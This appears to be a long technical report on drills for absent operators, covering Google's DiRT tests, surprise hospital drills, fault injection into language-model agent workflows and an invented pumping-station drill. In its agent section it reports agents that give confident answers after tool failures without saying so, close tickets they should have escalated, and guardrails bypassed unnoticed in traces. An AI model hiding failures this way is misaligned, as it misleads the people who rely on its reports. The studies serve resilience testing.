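The difference is clearest for human oversight. A company could install a stop button, train an operator to use it and describe both in its documents without finding out what happens when the operator is asleep. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, which is similar to writing down a drill's pass conditions. But the company chooses the thresholds, and nothing obliges it to test what happens when the operator is absent.

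Cars fall largely outside these articles because the AI Act doesn't directly impose the requirements on vehicles that need approval under EU vehicle law. A lane keeping system therefore still has to meet Regulation No. 157. The European Commission does have to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so the Act may influence later EU rules for such systems.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific technical ones, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline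 of April 2025. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025, but it deals with quality management, not with operators who fail to respond.

Companies that want such a test sooner can borrow the sequence from Regulation No. 157, but they should reconsider the numbers. The car waits 10 seconds because stopping on a motorway is dangerous and the driver may still respond. A forklift should stop first and then ask for help, because stopping in an aisle usually endangers nobody, while a forklift moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 15 metres in those 10 seconds.

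## Drills in which key staff are unavailable: Google's disaster recovery tests

Google tests whether other staff can take over when experts and managers are unavailable by keeping them out of the response to a staged disaster. The tests in Regulation No. 157 don't cover this, because they only show what a car does when its driver doesn't respond. Google's programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), covers data centres and offices rather than edge AI, but it is a useful model for drills with absent operators because it makes people unavailable as well as machines. In one test, a system recovered but was useless because the people who had to approve requests couldn't be reached.

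### How Google runs the tests

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded its disaster recovery testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme for years, gives the fullest account in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). Krishnan describes an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of engineers and operations staff. A technical team designs the major tests, reviews the smaller ones that individual teams write, and causes the larger outages itself. Coordinators schedule the tests so that they don't conflict.

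Both groups work from a command centre, where experts monitor every test in progress and can reverse one that goes wrong. Each test needs a plan for undoing it and a review by people from several departments. Even so, DiRT has caused accidental outages and cost Google some revenue.

Teams evidently know that the event is coming, because they can exempt a service that they expect to fail. An exempted service counts as a failure, and no team can claim a pass in advance. But teams don't always know what will break or when. In the exercise before Krishnan's article, Google shut down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice. Tom Limoncelli, a Google engineer who wrote a sidebar to the article, called DiRT a "week of hell" in the Everything Sysadmin blog post *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012).

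Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, to cut teams off from it. The testers took down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their own workstations. This failed because the testers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus, which left offices elsewhere to manage without it.

Google also excludes particular experts and leaders from the response. In slides in *Proceedings of the EMII Members Briefing*, Ward (2023), a Google director, lists four kinds of test, which are removing people with knowledge or experience and testing software, infrastructure and access controls. Nino (2026) still describes DiRT as a mixture of real and fictitious outages that test how teams respond.

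Google tracks the problems found in its tests in its ordinary system for software faults. In Limoncelli's sidebar, a fictionalised account of a test, the tester files a report on each problem as it appears. The reports carry a DiRT label so that others can check on them over the following months. *Disaster Planning*, a chapter by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues in a later Google book, recommends timing each stage of the response and, after discussion exercises, giving every action a named owner.

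The chapter describes a second simulated earthquake, in 2019. It lists the questions in that test, including how engineers elsewhere could take control of systems if the affected teams could not hand over authority, but it does not give the answers.

### Findings about the organisation

During the first earthquake test, a system that tracked internal approvals moved successfully to another location, so it would have passed a test of the software alone. But it was useless there because all the critical approvers were cut off in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

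Staff in other offices had to provide on-call cover for critical operations around the clock, but the outage had also affected the system needed to redirect alerts to them.

Google also tested its emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else. Nobody could have noticed the 40-person limit while only one person knew where to call, which is a good reason to repeat a drill after fixing the problems found in it.

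In a simulated power cut, a data centre had to buy large amounts of diesel for its generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where it was. An employee offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card. If the testers had checked only whether the generators would keep running, they might have counted his offer as a success.

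All of these examples come from the programme's own staff. Krishnan doesn't report how many tests failed or whether real outages became shorter, so her article shows that such weaknesses exist but not how often drills find them. Some outside evidence suggests that fixing them helps. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines the response to a terrorist attack within two months of exercises for such an event. Responders said that correcting a few basic faults beforehand had let them concentrate on supplying blood to patients, and that this had saved lives. This is their judgement, since nobody can observe how the response to the same attack would have gone without the exercises.

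### Announced and unannounced drills

Supporters of unannounced drills argue that people should practise under the conditions they will face. In *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*, Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017) point out that mass-casualty incidents usually come without notice, whereas typical hospital exercises are announced and heavily scripted. They developed a no-notice exercise and piloted it at nine hospitals to show that it was feasible. Surprise is especially important when testing whether someone answers an alert. If the warehouse supervisor knows that an alert will come at ten o'clock, a quick answer is little evidence of how they would respond on an ordinary night shift.

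Health officials recently used surprise to test escalation. Between January and June 2026, actors with simulated symptoms of avian influenza walked into emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, report these results:

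| What staff did | Drills |
|---|---|
| Gave the patient a mask and an isolation room | 44 of 73 (60%) |
| Notified the facility's infection control team, or planned to | 40 of 73 (55%) |
| Notified the health department, or planned to | 35 of 71 (49%) |

The organisers counted all 44 drills in the first row as successes, whether or not staff had told anyone about the case. By that standard, a forklift would pass if it stopped correctly but never alerted a supervisor. Some staff may have learned of the drills in advance, and there were no announced drills for comparison, so the results don't show how much difference the surprise made.

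The main objection to surprise drills is that they can hurt people. In ASIS International's *How to Prepare for Drills* (2010), an interviewee named Blankchtein says he doesn't run no-notice drills in hospitals, partly because confused members of the public might panic. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, imagines someone making a mistake during an operation because they believe a gunman is in the building. *Design of simulation-based medical education and advantages and disadvantages* cites a study in which about a third of staff found unannounced simulations stressful and unpleasant, even though they knew the period in which the simulations would take place.

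Direct comparisons of announced and unannounced drills don't clearly favor either kind. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, ran 13 announced and 5 unannounced simulations in a Canadian emergency department. Both kinds revealed about one hidden hazard per session, such as an equipment problem. The hospital cancelled four of the nine planned unannounced sessions, but only four of the 17 planned announced ones. In interviews, staff said they preferred to know in advance.

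Truchot and colleagues also found that the average number of patients who left without being seen rose from 3.8 in the six hours before an unannounced session to 8.4 in the six hours after it. For announced sessions, the average rose from 0.8 to 4.4. The increase was one patient larger for unannounced sessions, but there were only five of them, so this is weak evidence that surprise did any harm.

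Another comparison, *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams* (2019), found no significant difference in how much staff thought they had learned or how stressed they felt. The announced teams had only an hour's notice, according to *GENESISS 2*, a review of hospital simulations. The review concludes that unannounced drills are better for measuring response times and finding out who takes the lead.

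Whether to announce a drill therefore depends on what it is measuring. An announced drill can still reveal a missing cable, but warning staff may greatly change how long a supervisor takes to notice an alert. A warehouse could tell staff that a drill will take place in the next month without giving the day or hour, but anyone who might have to step in for safety should know the exact time. Google does something similar in its "Red Team" exercises, in which its own security staff attack the company. Robinson and colleagues write that senior leaders usually know about these exercises in advance but responders do not.

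### Live systems and copies

The second dispute is whether to test the system that people depend on or a copy. O'Reilly's *Run Experiments in Production* argues for testing the live system because a complete system contains much more than code. Krishnan adds that a copy may have a different configuration, which makes the result less realistic. For example, a copy of the warehouse's alert system might contain the deputy's correct phone number while the live system still has an old one.

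In one test, Google engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't reach key systems. Google's *Emergency Response* recounts that the engineers stopped the test immediately but couldn't reverse the change, because they had never tried the procedure in a test environment. They restored access by other means within an hour. The test supports running drills on live systems, because it exposed a dependency that a thorough review had missed. It also supports practising on a copy first, because the outage would probably have been shorter if the engineers had rehearsed the reversal. Google now requires that rehearsal before tests of this size.

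Google also argues that it is better for a system to fail while its best engineers are watching than at 2 am on a Saturday. A test can still keep the experts out of the response, while others in the command centre watch and end it if necessary.

Cost is another reason to use copies. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed simplified hospital simulations in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and suggest that these create time pressure and coordination problems similar to those of live drills, with much less expense and disruption. Robinson and colleagues recommend discussion exercises for events that nobody can stage, but want participants to carry out the steps they can, such as actually calling the forensics team if that is part of the plan.

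InfoQ's *Google Cloud Introduces Chaos Engineering Framework and Recipes for Distributed Systems* (2025) reports that, for most drills, Google Cloud recommends starting with a copy and then moving to the live system. A forklift drill needs a different compromise because nobody can undo a collision. Engineers can simulate the forklift, or run it in a closed aisle, and still send the alert through the real phone network to the real supervisor. This tests the contact list, the permissions and the people without putting anyone in front of a moving machine.

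### Four kinds of operator absence

Robinson and colleagues advise testing what happens when particular people are unavailable or fail to act. Testing this for the forklift takes more than switching off one phone. In the table, the forklift has stopped and sent an alert. The supervisor has two minutes to acknowledge the alert and five to make a decision, after which the alert goes to the deputy.

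| Absence | How to stage it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The supervisor gives their phone to an observer | The forklift stays still, and the alert reaches the deputy after two minutes |
| Late answer | The supervisor acknowledges the alert after one minute but chooses an action only after six | The alert reaches the deputy after five minutes, and the system rejects the supervisor's late choice |
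| Answer without authority | A colleague at the supervisor's desk tries to release the forklift | The system refuses, gives the reason and continues to look for someone with authority |
| Unreachable deputy | Neither the supervisor nor the deputy can receive the alert | The alert goes to a third person, or the forklift stays still and the log shows every failed attempt |

When the supervisor doesn't answer, colleagues may walk over and fetch them. That is sensible in a real emergency but spoils the test, so the observer should take the supervisor somewhere else and keep a separate line open for real problems. The forklift can't detect whether a supervisor has gone home or has a long queue of requests, as in the San Francisco blackout.

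A late answer is harder to handle because the system needs two timers, one for acknowledging the alert and one for resolving the problem. If acknowledging the alert stops the only timer, a supervisor who presses "OK" and is then called away can block the escalation all night. Robinson and colleagues suggest 15 minutes as a first limit on how long an engineer may struggle with a problem before passing it on, but the limit should probably be shorter when a forklift is blocking an aisle.

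The late answer can also be dangerous. Suppose the deputy takes over after five minutes, sees someone behind the forklift and tells it to wait. A minute later, the supervisor chooses "reverse" after looking at the first image. If the system obeys the most recent command, the forklift backs towards that person. The supervisor's authority over this decision should therefore end when the alert passes to the deputy, and the supervisor's screen should show that it has ended.

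Anyone nearby should be able to stop the forklift, because a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay. But releasing it can injure someone, so the system should check who is giving that order. A drill should also include the problem Google found with its approvals. If only the absent supervisor can appoint a substitute, a capable person beside the forklift may have no way to get permission.

One solution is an emergency login that bypasses the normal permissions. In one DiRT exercise, Google's engineers used such a login while the usual access service was down. The security team confirmed that the login had triggered the correct alert and that the request was legitimate. The warehouse drill should check that the login works, that someone else is told when it is used, and that the log records who used it.

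Adding a deputy may help less than expected, because a shared cause, such as a dead phone network or a staff meeting, can make both the supervisor and the deputy miss an alert. Suppose each misses 10% of alerts. If they miss alerts independently, both miss the same alert only 1% of the time. If a shared cause makes both miss 5% of alerts, and separate causes account for the rest, both miss about 5.3%. A third person with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 5.0%. A deputy in another building, on a different phone network, would help much more. Engineers should therefore stage this absence once by taking both people's phones away and once by cutting the warehouse's phone network while both are on duty.

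## Faults injected into workflows run by language-model agents

If a supervisor doesn't answer an alert, a timer can detect this, and the alert then goes to the deputy. The loss of a tool that a language-model agent needs is harder to detect, because the agent usually produces an answer anyway. In one experiment with faulty tools, agents finished 93% of their runs, but the average score for their answers fell by 60%. Other experiments suggest that incomplete or altered data is more dangerous than an obvious error, and that the fault is hard to find afterwards, even with a detailed log.

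### How an outage becomes an answer

A language model is a program that generates text, like the one behind a chatbot. An agent is software that has a language model choose the next step in a task, carries out that step, returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is finished. Many steps are tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to search a database or send a command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these requests and their replies, so one agent can use tools from many suppliers.

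Suppose the warehouse adds an agent that helps the supervisor with stopped forklifts. For each alert, it calls one tool for the traffic map and another for the latest camera image, then recommends releasing the forklift or keeping it stopped. If the map service is down, an ordinary program would do whatever its programmers specified for that error, or crash. The agent instead receives the error as text, and the model generates the next step. It may call the map tool again, try another tool, make a recommendation without the map or report that the map is missing. Its choice can differ between runs.

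Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, separate errors into three kinds that need different responses. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, such as a dropped connection; change the call after an error it can correct, such as an empty field; and stop and tell the user after an error it can't fix, such as a missing permission. In their tests of six mid-sized open models, five repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

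Repeating a call can also be dangerous because, as Woo and colleagues point out, an operation that times out may still have taken effect. For example, a forklift may reverse two metres as commanded, but the command times out because the forklift's confirmation is lost. If the agent sends the command again, the forklift reverses four metres in total.

### Obvious errors and plausible replies

Agents handle tool errors much better than bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes test software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies in twelve ways. Five agent configurations passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of the tests in which a tool returned poor data.

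Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined tool faults with repeated runs and reworded instructions. The benchmark has 20 tasks in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long since superseded, and ran each task twice per setting. The main measure is the probability that an agent succeeds every time in k runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is:

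pass(k) = p^k

An agent that handles 90% of alerts correctly would get through ten in a row without a mistake only 35% of the time. When Gupta measured pairs of runs on the travel tasks, agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs, but both runs succeeded in only 75% of pairs.

Rewording the instructions, for example by adding irrelevant details or a correction halfway through, reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Adding tool faults reduced it further, to 84.0%. A drill should therefore vary both the wording of the supervisor's instructions and the tool that fails.

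Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, were the most harmful tool fault. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But some agents abandoned the task when they only had to wait, and that failure is worth testing for.

AgentChaos, a software package from 2026, intercepts traffic between an agent and its language model and alters the model's responses. This matters if the warehouse agent runs on site but its model runs in the cloud. The package offers 65 fault settings. In tests on five agent systems and four models, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 50 percentage points in the worst case. According to AgentChaos, truncated and empty responses did more harm than the most severe faults because they spread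 unnoticed. For example, "release forklift 7 when the aisle is clear" loses its safety condition if the response ends after "7".

### Faults drawn from real incidents

Engineers who invent their own faults may choose unlikely ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its faults on problem reports instead. The team collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP tools, classified them with a language model and checked a sample by hand. About 14,800 described a failure. The team then built a tool that injects each type of fault in roughly the proportion found in those discussions.

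| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of faults chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about a third of its words replaced | 14% |
| No reply | Nothing, because the call hangs | 8% |
| Invalid output | Data of the wrong type, such as a number instead of text | 4% |
| Delay | A correct reply 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
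| Minor mistake | A reply with small changes to about one word in twelve | 1.4% |

About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they affected every later tool call in the run. People probably report lasting problems more often than brief ones, so the team describes the mix as a stress test.

Two open models, one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 120 billion, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Each combination of model, task and framework ran three times without the fault injector, three times with the injector passing replies through unchanged, and three times with it adding faults, making 1,350 runs in total. A separate language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

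The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 in the pass-through runs to 3.23 in the runs with faults. But 93% of the runs with faults still finished, compared with 98% of the pass-through runs, so an operator who monitored only whether runs finished would hardly have noticed the faults.

Part of the fall in scores was unavoidable, because no agent can complete a task that requires a tool when every tool returns an error. The scores therefore measure how much the agents relied on their tools, but not how sensibly they reacted to losing them.

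The larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", overstates this result, because both models come from the same family and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It is reasonable to conclude that a company shouldn't assume a larger model will make its workflow fault-tolerant.

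After a failed call, the agents switched to another tool in 57% of cases, repeated the call in 21% and answered without further tool calls in 22%. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. The team also read some of the larger model's reasoning between steps and found no example of it working out whether an error was permanent or temporary.

### One fault, from tool reply to final answer

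One of the team's cases shows how a fault can disappear before the final answer:

1. A user asks about upcoming AI conferences, and the agent calls a tool that lists events.
2. The injector replaces the reply with an error that denies access.
3. The model's written reasoning notes that the tool calls have failed and that it must rely on its own knowledge.
4. The agent gives a detailed answer based on what the model learned in training.
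5. The judging model gives the answer 9.4 out of 10 for completing the task and 9.8 for appropriate use of tools.

The answer was accurate because well-known conferences appear often in the training data. But a model can't learn the forklifts' current positions in training, so if the warehouse agent responded to a missing traffic map in the same way, it would have to invent them.

In another case, the agent told the user that it couldn't use the map search tool and offered to try something else, and it scored zero on every measure. For a forklift near people, reporting the failure like this would be the better response, so a drill needs its own pass conditions and can't simply adopt a benchmark's scores.

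To find out how much damage a fault did, engineers need a matched run, which repeats the task with the same model and settings but no fault. For example, 27 of the 450 runs with faults produced a plausible answer with little sign of proper tool use, but so did 21 of the 450 matched runs. Most of these answers therefore reflect how the agents normally behave.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, use matched runs to calculate the loss that a fault causes:

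L = F / S

S is the number of runs with an injected fault whose matched fault-free run succeeded, and F is the number of those S runs that failed. Suppose the warehouse agent fails in 60 of 100 runs with a fault, and 20 of those 60 tasks also fail without it. The other 80 tasks succeed without the fault (S = 80), and 40 of them fail with it (F = 40), so L is F / S = 40 / 80, or 50%. Without the matched runs, engineers would have blamed the fault for all 60 failures.

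One matched run per task may not be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If an agent randomly fails in 10% of its fault-free runs, even a harmless fault will appear to cause a 10% loss. Engineers can measure this background variation by comparing fault-free runs with one another.

Random variation affects timing too. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was about 7 seconds. A few very slow runs probably account for most of the average increase, and some of those might have been slow without the delay.

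### Incomplete messages between agents

Some workflows divide a task among several agents, so that one might plan the work, another collect evidence, a third check it and a fourth make the decision. Zhou and colleagues tested 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, the discussion site Reddit, programming and office work, using three models and three ways of connecting the agents. The main experiment injected faults into requests to the agent doing the work and into the evidence that agent passed on. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and about 80% of those failed.

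The team counted a failure as silent if the workflow failed without first rejecting the message or stopping. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, though the share depended heavily on which fault was injected.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
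| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

An agent can time out if a message never arrives, but it may treat a partial message as complete. In one Reddit task, the injector removed three required pieces of evidence from a message, and the checking agent accepted what remained. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. The high failure rate therefore partly reflects a strict definition of success. That definition makes sense for a forklift, because a supervisor can't check even a correct recommendation without the evidence.

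Adding a second message route helped far more than changing the model. About 3% of the faulty runs succeeded when each message had only one route, compared with 53% when a second route carried the evidence directly to the deciding agent. In a matched comparison, adding the second route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

The second route had an advantage in the experiment, however, because it carried a copy of the evidence made before the injector altered the message. In a warehouse, both routes might use the same network or read from the same outdated map. In further tests, Zhou and colleagues found that recovery fails when the same fault reaches every route.

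Letting the agent observe the situation again can also help. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, the injector removed a tool result while the agent was still working. The agent later obtained another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The warehouse agent should therefore be able to request a fresh map and image before it makes a recommendation.

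Engineers can catch many incomplete messages with ordinary code. The program that delivers the message can block it if the forklift's position, the image or either timestamp is missing. This check wouldn't detect a wrong position in the right format.

### Finding the fault in the records

After a failure, engineers usually work from telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. An agent's telemetry typically includes a trace, which lists each model response, tool call and message with its time, duration and content. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, which tests whether language models can find a fault from a trace. AgentChaosBench is separate from the AgentChaos package.

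The benchmark has 275 traces from five agent systems, with 25 for each of ten fault types and 25 without a fault. The faults include failed or slow tools, corrupted replies, repeated calls, calls to the wrong tool or agent, and bypassed guardrails, which are checks that should block forbidden requests. The team removed every label that would reveal the fault, then asked models to identify the fault's type and location without any examples.

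Models with up to 14 billion parameters identified the correct fault type in 13.6% to 19.2% of cases. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, reached 24.8%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types. The highest accuracy for locating the fault was 31%, and no model got both type and location right in more than 22% of cases. Truncated model responses seem to be even harder to diagnose, as AgentChaos reports an accuracy of 4.3% for them.

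These results are a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose language model to explain an incident. But a few lines of ordinary code could detect two of the faults, because a failed tool leaves an error status in the trace and a loop leaves at least three identical calls. A company should probably write such checks first and use a language model only for the faults they miss.

Some faults are visible only when a trace is compared with a fault-free one. For example, a trace may show a call to a working tool with no sign that the agent meant to call a different one. When Zhang and colleagues also gave models the matching fault-free trace, the models recognised a larger share of oversized replies, by up to 55 percentage points, and some delays and wrong destinations became easier to identify. Bypassed guardrails remained almost impossible to find. In those traces, the guardrail records a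 pass for a request it should have blocked, so the reader has to know the rule to see the fault.

The warehouse's correction log would record what the supervisor changed, but engineers also need to know what happened inside the agent before the supervisor saw the alert.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The tool's full reply, next to what the agent wrote about it | Data that the agent invented or left out |
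| A fingerprint of each message from both sender and receiver | A message that changed or lost its end on the way |
| The intended tool and the one that replied | A call that went to the wrong place |
| The rule, input and result of every safety check | A check that approved something it should have blocked |
| Time spent waiting, separately from time spent working | A delay hidden inside a long step |

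The tracing tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues built can record a fingerprint of each message, which is a short code calculated from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. Waiting time needs to be recorded separately because other work can hide a delay. When Zhang and colleagues added about 15 seconds to messages between agents, the delayed runs ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than their matched runs.

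The size of full traces matters if the agent has to store them during an outage. One step in the benchmark filled 13,802 characters, and a trace can have about 100 steps, so it would take up about 1.4 megabytes if every step were that long. The team's short format reduces the same step to 245 characters by keeping its duration, the length of its output and the first few words. That is enough to find a slow tool, but the missing text might contain the instruction that sent the forklift the wrong way. It would be safer to keep the full text for any run that leads to a command.

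### Stopping and asking a person

Few of these experiments test whether an agent asks a person for help, and none involves a machine that could hurt someone. Gupta's tools change entries in a simulated database. Several of Iannillo's tasks use live services, such as maps and weather, but the study excludes workflows that include a person.

Iannillo's study used the hardware closest to that of an edge system. Both models ran on a single Mac Studio, a desktop computer with 96 gigabytes of memory that would fit in a warehouse control room. The 1,350 runs took about 58 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes each. An agent that slow couldn't decide whether a moving forklift should brake, though it could advise a supervisor about one that had already stopped. Each run could take up to 50 minutes, so some that counted as finished might have been too slow to be useful in a warehouse aisle. The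 computer had normal power and cooling, and the experiment did not cut its network connection.

In ReliabilityBench's customer support tasks, the agent has a tool for escalating tickets to a more senior team. Gupta observed that agents sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated, but didn't report how often. This is a serious failure for a drill, because everyone else will assume that a closed ticket means the problem is solved.

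Woo and colleagues tested more directly whether agents stop and tell the user about errors they can't fix. They added a note to the conversation with the kind of error and what to do next, and found that the note's position affected what the models did. One version raised success on a benchmark with explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. In a small test, it also improved how a coding agent reported access failures. But it didn't measurably improve results on a benchmark that included silently corrupted data, probably because software can't add a note about an error it hasn't detected.

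This is useful evidence that agents can follow an instruction to stop. It doesn't show that they would recognise when to stop without being told, or that the message would reach someone with authority to act. In a warehouse, for example, the user might be a driver who can't release the forklift.

Another approach is to replace an agent when it times out or repeatedly produces poor work, as the system in *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) does. In one set of programming tasks, randomly shutting down agents reduced the system's accuracy only from 75% to 71%. Replacement works well when an agent has crashed, but a new agent with the same faulty map is no better informed. After one or two replacements, the system should alert a person.

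AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to test agents for "graceful failure and meaningful escalation" when a business process is disrupted. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault injection at least once a month, with written criteria for acceptable degradation and recovery time. The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no results showing how often agents pass.

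The warehouse could test escalation in three separate runs, with the map tool returning an error in one, half a map in another and a twenty-minute-old map in the third. To pass, the agent must not recommend releasing the forklift, and the supervisor must receive an alert listing what is missing or out of date. Ordinary software should also block the release if the map is incomplete or too old, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's recommendation. Engineers should test the agent with this block both on and off, because the block could otherwise hide a failure to escalate.

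Matched fault-free runs are important here too, because an agent that referred every alert to the supervisor would pass every test that included a fault. Suppose the agent handles 300 alerts per shift and asks for unnecessary help with 20% of them. At 30 seconds each, those 60 requests would take up half an hour of the supervisor's time, and a forklift that needed help might have to wait behind them.

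## A complete drill, worked through for a water pumping station

A severe storm can cut a pumping station's cloud link, disturb its sensors and keep its operator busy elsewhere, all within an hour. A drill that tests these problems one at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when they coincide. This example drill injects all three faults at a wastewater pumping station, first separately and then together. The station, its staff and all the numbers, including the test results, are invented.

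### The station and its safe state

The station pumps wastewater and rainwater from an underground tank up to a treatment works. The tank has a floor area of 40 square metres. If the water falls to 1 metre, the pumps draw in air, which can damage them. If it rises to 4 metres, the tank overflows.

A model on the station's own computer adjusts the pumps every few seconds. It takes the water level from a sensor above the tank and from a camera pointed at a scale painted on the wall. A cloud service sets the day's pumping plan, such as lowering the water before the afternoon peak. A duty operator and a deputy are on call at home. The cloud link runs over a cable, but the station also has a mobile modem, which it uses to call the operators and receive their commands.

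A forklift is usually safe when it stands still, but a tank fills up when its pumps stop. At this station, "stopping" therefore means that the model stops adjusting the pumps and the station holds a preset rate of 70 litres a second. The engineers can calculate how long a preset rate is safe:

t = A × h / |I − P|

A is the floor area, h is the distance between the water and the limit it is moving towards, I is the inflow and P is the pump rate. Suppose the water is at 1.8 metres. In dry weather, 60 litres a second flow in, so the pumps remove 10 litres a second more than arrives. At that rate, the 32 cubic metres above the lower limit take 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes, to drain.

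| Preset rate | Dry weather (60 litres a second flow in) | Storm (130 litres a second flow in) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 litres a second | 53 minutes until the pumps draw in air | 24 minutes until the tank overflows |
| 100 litres a second | 13 minutes until the pumps draw in air | 49 minutes until the tank overflows |

Neither rate is safe for long in both kinds of weather. The engineers choose 70 because its worst case leaves 24 minutes instead of 13. This also sets a deadline for the operators, because in a storm somebody with authority has to change the rate within 24 minutes. (Two float switches, wired directly to the pumps, should step in just before either limit, but the response shouldn't depend on them.)

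### The expected response

Before injecting anything, the engineers write down what should happen:

1. If the two level readings differ by more than 20 centimetres, the station holds 70 litres a second within 30 seconds. It keeps to that rate until an authorised person changes it.
2. The station calls the duty operator as soon as it holds the rate. If the duty operator hasn't acknowledged the call after two minutes, it calls the deputy.
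3. With each call, it sends a text message containing both readings and their times, the last cloud instruction and the options.
4. It stores the person's correction locally and uploads it exactly once when the cloud link returns.

If the cloud link alone fails, the station keeps running on the stored plan for the day and doesn't call anyone during the first hour. Without this rule, nobody could judge whether a call during a short outage was necessary.

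AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* has a template for such statements, with places for the fault, the safeguard that should limit it and a measurable result. For the station, it could read, "If the level sensor freezes during a cloud outage and the duty operator doesn't answer, the station will hold 70 litres a second and call the deputy, and the water will stay between 1.3 and 3 metres." AWS also advises against running an experiment that the team already expects to fail. It's better to repair the known weakness first and use the drill to test what the team is unsure about.

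The drill needs an answer key showing which of the options in the message are acceptable. The operator can keep the preset rate and send a technician, let the model continue with the camera alone, or let it continue with the level sensor alone. When the level sensor is frozen, the engineers accept either of the first two options.

The times in the message can mislead. A frozen sensor may send the same value every second with a new time attached, so the message could show 2.00 metres and 1.80 metres, both one second old, and the operator couldn't tell which was wrong. If the message also shows that the first reading hasn't changed for three minutes, although the pumps were removing far more water than flowed in, the operator can be fairly sure that the first sensor is frozen.

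"Exactly once" is also harder than it looks, because a lost confirmation can make the station upload the same correction twice. The usual solution is to number each correction and resend it until the cloud service confirms it, while the service ignores any number it already has. Engineers can test this by cutting the link again after the upload arrives but before the confirmation gets back. Wording a correction as "set the rate to 60" is also safer than "reduce the rate by 10", because repeating it changes nothing.

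### Eight combinations of three faults

The engineers inject three faults. They cut the cloud link in both directions, freeze the level sensor's reading and have an observer take the duty operator's phone. Each fault is either present or absent, so there are eight combinations.

| Run | Faults injected | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Follow the cloud plan; call nobody |
| 2 | Cloud link cut | Follow the stored plan; call nobody; upload the log on reconnection |
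| 3 | Level sensor frozen | Hold the preset rate; the duty operator decides |
| 4 | Duty operator silent | Follow the cloud plan; call nobody |
| 5 | Link cut, sensor frozen | Hold the preset rate; the duty operator decides; upload the correction once on reconnection |
| 6 | Link cut, operator silent | Follow the stored plan; call nobody; upload the log on reconnection |
| 7 | Sensor frozen, operator silent | Hold the preset rate; call the deputy after two minutes; the deputy decides |
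| 8 | All three | As in run 7, then upload the correction once on reconnection |

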